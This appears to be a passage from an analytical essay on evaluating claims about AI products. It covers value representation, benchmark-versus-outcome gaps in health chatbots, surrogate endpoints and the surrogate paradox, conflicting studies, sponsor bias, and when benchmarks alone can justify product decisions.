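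Before the conversations in PRISM, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with values averaged 54, and its ratings varied widely. These stated preferences corresponded only weakly to the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular replies, but they are still a reason to doubt that most people would give up accuracy for agreement.

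On political questions, people may prefer neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral reply as one that gets as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. Suppose 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one reply, while 65% of each side approve of a second. If the sides are equal in size, both replies average 65% approval, but only the second is balanced. Stray collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people and found that default replies from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Unlike a comparison with survey answers, this test can reward a reply that explains both sides well.

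People don't always want neutrality. In PRISM, participants gave lower ratings to replies that refused to engage or said that an AI has no personal opinions. Someone planning a parent's funeral may need advice that takes their customs seriously, and an assistant that defaults to secular American customs would serve them badly. Representation probably matters most for questions like this, where there is no correct answer and the user's values should guide the advice. Even then, those values may differ from the national average.

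Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. When a company sells such simulations to pollsters, the product's benefit is matching the population's distribution of answers. The company should be able to show that its simulations reproduce real survey results, using questions whose human answers the model could not have seen in training.

### "Reflects the values of Brazil" as a claim that could fail

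The company with the Brazilian slogan first has to decide what "reflects" means. If it wants to tell Brazilians that the assistant suits them, it could claim, "When Brazilians ask for advice about family, religion or work, they find that our Brazilian version respects their values more often than our international version does."

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the Brazilian app, in Portuguese, with free-text replies |
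| Population | A representative sample of Brazilian adults |
| Requests | 60 everyday questions, chosen before anyone sees the replies |
| Comparator | The company's international version, also in Portuguese and without a label |
| Outcome | Share of people who say that the reply respects their values |
| Smallest effect that counts | 5 percentage points |
| Refuted if | The whole 95% confidence interval is below 5 points |

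If the share rises from 70% to 80%, the company would need about 1,160 people per version, each judging one reply, to have an 80% chance that the whole interval is above 5 points. It should also report results separately for evangelicals, Catholics and people with no religion. Independent reviewers should check the replies for factual accuracy, so that the Brazilian version can't win by repeating what people already believe.

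The company could make a claim about survey answers that is easier to test, such as "On 150 questions from the World Values Survey, our assistant's answers are closer to Brazilians' answers than Argentinians' answers are." It would have to name the questions and the distance measure in advance, sample dozens of the assistant's answers to each question, and repeat the test with reworded questions and reversed options. If Argentinians' answers were closer than the assistant's to Brazilians' answers under any of the planned formats, the company would have to drop the claim or limit it to the formats where it held.

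## Why the kinds of evidence disagree

A health chatbot can answer 90% of written cases correctly, satisfy most of its users and still barely improve their decisions. These findings can all be accurate because each kind of evidence covers only some of the steps that have to go right for a model's knowledge to improve a person's health.

### From a good model to a better outcome

A product like this has to get through four stages: what the model knows, what it tells people in conversation, what they accept, and what happens to them afterwards. In an invented example, a model gives the right advice about seeking care in 90% of written cases. In conversation it does so only 80% of the time, because people leave out symptoms. Users follow 60% of the right advice. Everyone else either got wrong advice or ignored right advice, and a tenth of them choose correctly anyway. The share of users who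 choose correctly is:

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.48 + 0.052 ≈ 53%

Without the chatbot, 50% of people choose correctly, so a model that is right 90% of the time helps about 3 people in 100.

Suppose the company releases a better model, which is right in 95% of written cases and 84% of conversations. It makes half as many mistakes on the written cases as the old one, but the share of users who choose correctly rises only to about 55%. If the company instead kept the old model and rewrote its replies so that users followed 70% of the right advice, the share would rise to 60%. If users followed only 55% of the right advice, they would do slightly worse than people without the chatbot, though the benchmark score would still be 90%.

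The least certain number here is the tenth who choose correctly without following right advice. It is low compared with the 50% who choose correctly without the chatbot, perhaps because some people abandon a good decision after getting wrong advice. If it were a quarter, 61% of users would choose correctly. The company can't learn this number from its benchmark or its chat logs, because neither records what people decide.

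The effect shrinks again at the last stage, from decisions to health. Among 1,000 users, 32 more make the right decision. If one right decision in 20 improves someone's health, one or two more people are healthier. A trial would need about 3,800 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in decisions, and far more to detect the improvement in health.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) broke down the results of the UK chatbot trial in a similar way.

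| Stage | Share that named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the doctors' complete case | 95% |
| Model reads a single message from a participant | 83% |
| Model has a full conversation with a participant | 64% |
| Participant gives a final answer | 34% |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of the drop to assumptions about how people talk to the model, which a better benchmark could correct. The other 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which researchers can only measure by observing them. The split comes from a single trial, and Raman and colleagues don't expect the same numbers elsewhere. But it suggests that even an excellent benchmark would have missed about half the drop.

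### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths can take many years. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. A benchmark score is also a substitute for direct measurement when a company uses it as evidence of benefit.

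In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists as four conditions. For a chatbot, with the quality of advice as the surrogate and the right decision as the outcome, they would be:

- The chatbot changes how often people decide correctly.
- It changes the quality of the advice they get.
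- People who get better advice decide correctly more often.
- Among people whose advice is equally good, those with the chatbot decide correctly as often as those without it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is whether someone has the chatbot. Reynolds's formula for chains of evidence requires the same kind of condition. AI Consult may well violate this condition, because clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. A good note written that way may reflect less thought than an equally good note that a clinician wrote alone.

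Correlation between a proxy and an outcome is not enough to show that a product improves the outcome. For example, a company might measure whether people finish with a clear plan, because people with a clear plan tend to make better decisions.

| Right decisions | With a clear plan | Without one | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 56 of 100 |
| Chatbot | 42 of 70 (60%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 51 of 100 |

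In both groups, people with a clear plan decide correctly twice as often as those without one. The chatbot raises the number of people with a clear plan from 40 to 70, yet fewer people decide correctly. Without the chatbot, having a plan is a sign that someone understands the situation, but the chatbot gives people plans whether or not they understand it.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. It has happened with a real drug. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart problems. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, a drug that reduced these arrhythmias was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart problems.

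*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three weaker conditions that together rule out the paradox: people with higher surrogate scores have better outcomes, the treatment doesn't lower the scores, and people with the same score do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The invented chatbot fails the third, since people with a plan choose correctly 60% of the time with the chatbot and 80% without it. If a company showed that its product met all three, it would know that the product helps, but not how much. But the company has to measure outcomes to check the third condition, and Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that evaluators rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent.

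One study of outcomes is also not enough to validate a proxy for later products. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Among patients who take drugs before surgery, those with no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation have less than half the rate of later events such as relapse or death. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no invasive cancer left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events. Other proxies do much better. In trials of one group of breast cancer drugs, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

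A good surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding figure for the time patients live before their disease worsens was 98% in older trials and 46% in a later analysis. Buyse and colleagues suggest that one reason is the growing number of effective treatments available after the disease worsens. AI products and their users' alternatives change much faster than cancer treatment.

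*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to AI products. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can release a change based on a benchmark result, without running an A/B test. The company needs records of many similar past changes, showing how each one affected the benchmark and users. In his invented example of a customer support chatbot, benchmark effects explain 60% of the variation in effects on users, which would make the benchmark a fairly good proxy. If the company accepts a 10% risk of being wrong about any change it releases or rejects, it can make only about 20% of its decisions from the benchmark alone and still needs an A/B test for the other 80%.

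Once the company relies on the benchmark, it also stops learning whether the benchmark still works, because it no longer measures how users respond to the changes it releases. Schultzberg recommends continuing to test a random sample of those changes on users. Even then, the company validates the benchmark only against the metric used in the A/B test, and if that metric is engagement, it is another proxy for benefit.

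### Real and apparent conflicts

Two studies of a product really conflict only if they test the same claim about the same system and population, against the same comparator, and are precise enough to rule out each other's results. Most of the disagreements in earlier sections fail at least one of these conditions.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Microsoft showed that Copilot can summarize documents, but not that people get more work done |
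| Population | A language model greatly helped medical students with diagnosis, but chatbots did not help the public |
| Comparator | An ordinary chatbot improved on deciding alone, while a flattering one looked harmful next to a disapproving one |
| Version | Programmers were slower with AI tools in early 2025, and the same people seemed faster with newer ones |
| Precision | AI Consult improved notes, but its trial was too small to settle a modest effect on patients |

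Two studies can test different systems under the same model name, and the difference is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through their websites and through APIs, and accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about which product is better because one used the website and the other used the API.

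Low precision is probably the most common reason studies seem to conflict when they don't. Suppose one study finds that an assistant improves decisions by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 9, and another finds 2 points, with an interval from −2 to 6. A journalist might report the first as a success and the second as a failure. But the difference between them is 3 points, with an interval from about −2.5 to 8.5, so the two results are compatible with the same effect.

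The same thing can happen within a single trial. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated trials of cancer screening. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the number of advanced cancers, but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. At least 39% of such trials would therefore find a significant effect on the proxy but no significant effect on deaths, even if the proxy were perfect. So AI Consult's trial doesn't show that better notes are useless to patients.

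A biased grader can create a conflict in the evidence. In Schultzberg's example, a new version of a product gives good answers 2 percentage points more often than the old one. If the AI model that grades the answers recognizes 90% of the old version's good answers and 87% of the new version's, the improvement looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more answers makes the wrong figure more precise but doesn't correct it. People could discover the problem by checking a sample of answers from both versions.

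*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, comes closer to a real conflict in the evidence. The study evaluated a language model that gave health workers in Nigeria feedback on their patients' care. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who reviewed the notes without knowing which plans had AI help preferred the AI-assisted plans. But physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests gave mixed results, with fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more negative tests for anemia and urinary infections.

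Both groups of physicians judged the quality of care with the same tool, so a difference between products can't explain their disagreement. Most plausibly, people who read notes can see how well a plan is written but not whether it suits the patient. For a claim about patient care, the clinic physicians' judgments and the laboratory tests are better evidence. The academic reviews would still support a claim that the tool produces better-written plans.

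### Who ran the study, and who can check it

A company's study may be more favorable than an independent one because the two measured different outcomes. Both the AI Consult study that OpenAI paid for and a more independent trial of the tool found better notes. Their headlines differed mainly because the trial's main outcome was treatment failure. Before discounting a study because of its sponsor, it helps to check whether independent researchers get the same result when they measure the same thing.

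Sponsors have more influence over what gets measured and what gets published. Suppose the company with the invented chatbot, whose true benefit is about 3 points, runs several trials with 600 people per arm. In a trial of that size, a result is statistically significant only if the measured benefit is at least 5.7 points, which happens about one time in five. If the company publishes only those trials, the average published benefit will be about 7 points, more than double the true benefit, even if every trial is well run and honestly reported. Preregistration helps because it lets outsiders see how many trials the company started.

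Outside researchers often can't repeat a company's tests on the deployed system because they face limits that the company doesn't. Companies generally don't reveal exactly which model answers a question on their websites, and Wang and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the websites' behavior by changing the API's settings. Access is also slow. The team asked no more than 150 questions every three hours to respect the companies' limits. Collecting the data took from March to May 2026, even though the team used a version of six standard benchmarks that had 858 questions instead of 28,659.

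Conversation logs are even harder to obtain. Anthropic's researchers could study the values Claude expresses in hundreds of thousands of real conversations because they work for Anthropic. Users' privacy is a good reason not to publish such logs, but companies can offer controlled access. Agweyu and colleagues published AI Consult's full instructions and promised to deposit de-identified notes, AI advice and patient outcomes in a public repository within a year. Outsiders can also ask to test a demonstration version, for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. This would let them check how the tool responds to cases they choose, but not repeat the trial.

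When nobody outside a company can test its product, readers have reason to trust a favorable company study less, particularly if the company chose the outcome measure after seeing the data. But the lack of independent evidence doesn't show that the product fails.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Whether evidence from users outranks a benchmark depends on the claim being tested. For example, the UK trial doesn't refute the claim that GPT-4o can name a relevant condition when given a complete case, because GPT-4o did so about 95% of the time.

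| Claim | Evidence that prevails | A narrower claim if that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: "can recognize emergencies" | Tests of the deployed system on cases with agreed answers | "The model recognized 95 of 100 written emergencies" |
| Output quality: "gives excellent advice" | Blinded expert ratings of replies to a representative sample of real requests | "Physicians preferred its replies to these 500 questions" |
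| Outcome: "helps you decide when to see a doctor" | A randomized comparison of the intended users' decisions | "Explains the kinds of care available" |
| Experience: "people enjoy using it" | Reports from a representative sample of users, including those who quit | "Most current users who answered our survey enjoy it" |
| Representation: "reflects the values of Brazil" | Blinded judgments of its replies by a representative sample of Brazilians | "Its answers to these 150 survey questions are close to Brazilians' answers" |

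Representation claims depend on replies more than survey answers because a model's stated values can conflict with the actions it chooses.

How far more direct evidence overrides less direct evidence depends on its precision. If a trial is too small to settle an outcome claim, a high benchmark score can't settle it either, so the company should drop the claim for now and advertise what the benchmark shows. If the trial rules out the advertised benefit, the company can't use the benchmark to defend the claim.

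Narrowing a claim works only if readers understand the narrower version. The NAD did not accept that the word "say" limited Microsoft's productivity figures to a survey result, and readers may likewise take "recognized 95 of 100 written emergencies" as a promise about their own chest pain. A copy test could show whether they do. The company could also follow a rule from Manyara and colleagues' checklist, under which researchers name both the surrogate and the outcome it replaces, and report whether anyone has validated the connection. In an analysis of medical trials published in 2005 and 2006, only 37 of 109 reports that used a surrogate as their main outcome discussed its validity.

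### Are benchmarks enough when little is at stake?

One could argue that benchmarks are enough for an email assistant or a photo editor, even if they aren't for medical advice, because mistakes do little harm, dissatisfied users can leave, and a trial may cost more than the product earns. Raman and colleagues partly support this view. They argue that evaluations in areas such as coding are representative of deployment because developers can test software in isolation, which they can't do with patients.

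The argument works when the output is itself the benefit. If an app copies the totals from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet, a test on a representative sample of receipts shows almost everything a buyer wants to know, because nobody has to interpret advice or change their behavior. The same would be true of an app that copied drug doses, even though mistakes there could be deadly. Coding benchmarks can show that a tool writes working code, but the programmers in METR's first trial took longer with such tools. A company that advertises saved time has to measure time, even if a false claim wouldn't badly hurt anyone.

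A proxy can be inaccurate even when the stakes are low. Schultzberg tested one on headlines from the news site Upworthy, where a poor choice loses little more than some clicks. A language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. Across 183 experiments, changes in this rating explained about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The test was a little unfair, because vague headlines can attract clicks by withholding information. But a company could easily choose a mismatched benchmark like this one if it never compared the scores with what users did.

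Low stakes do justify accepting more mistakes. In Schultzberg's support chatbot example, a company that tolerates a 10% risk of error on each decision can settle 20% of its changes with the benchmark alone. If it tolerates a 20% risk, it can settle about 39%. The company can calculate that risk only because it has already tested many similar changes on users.
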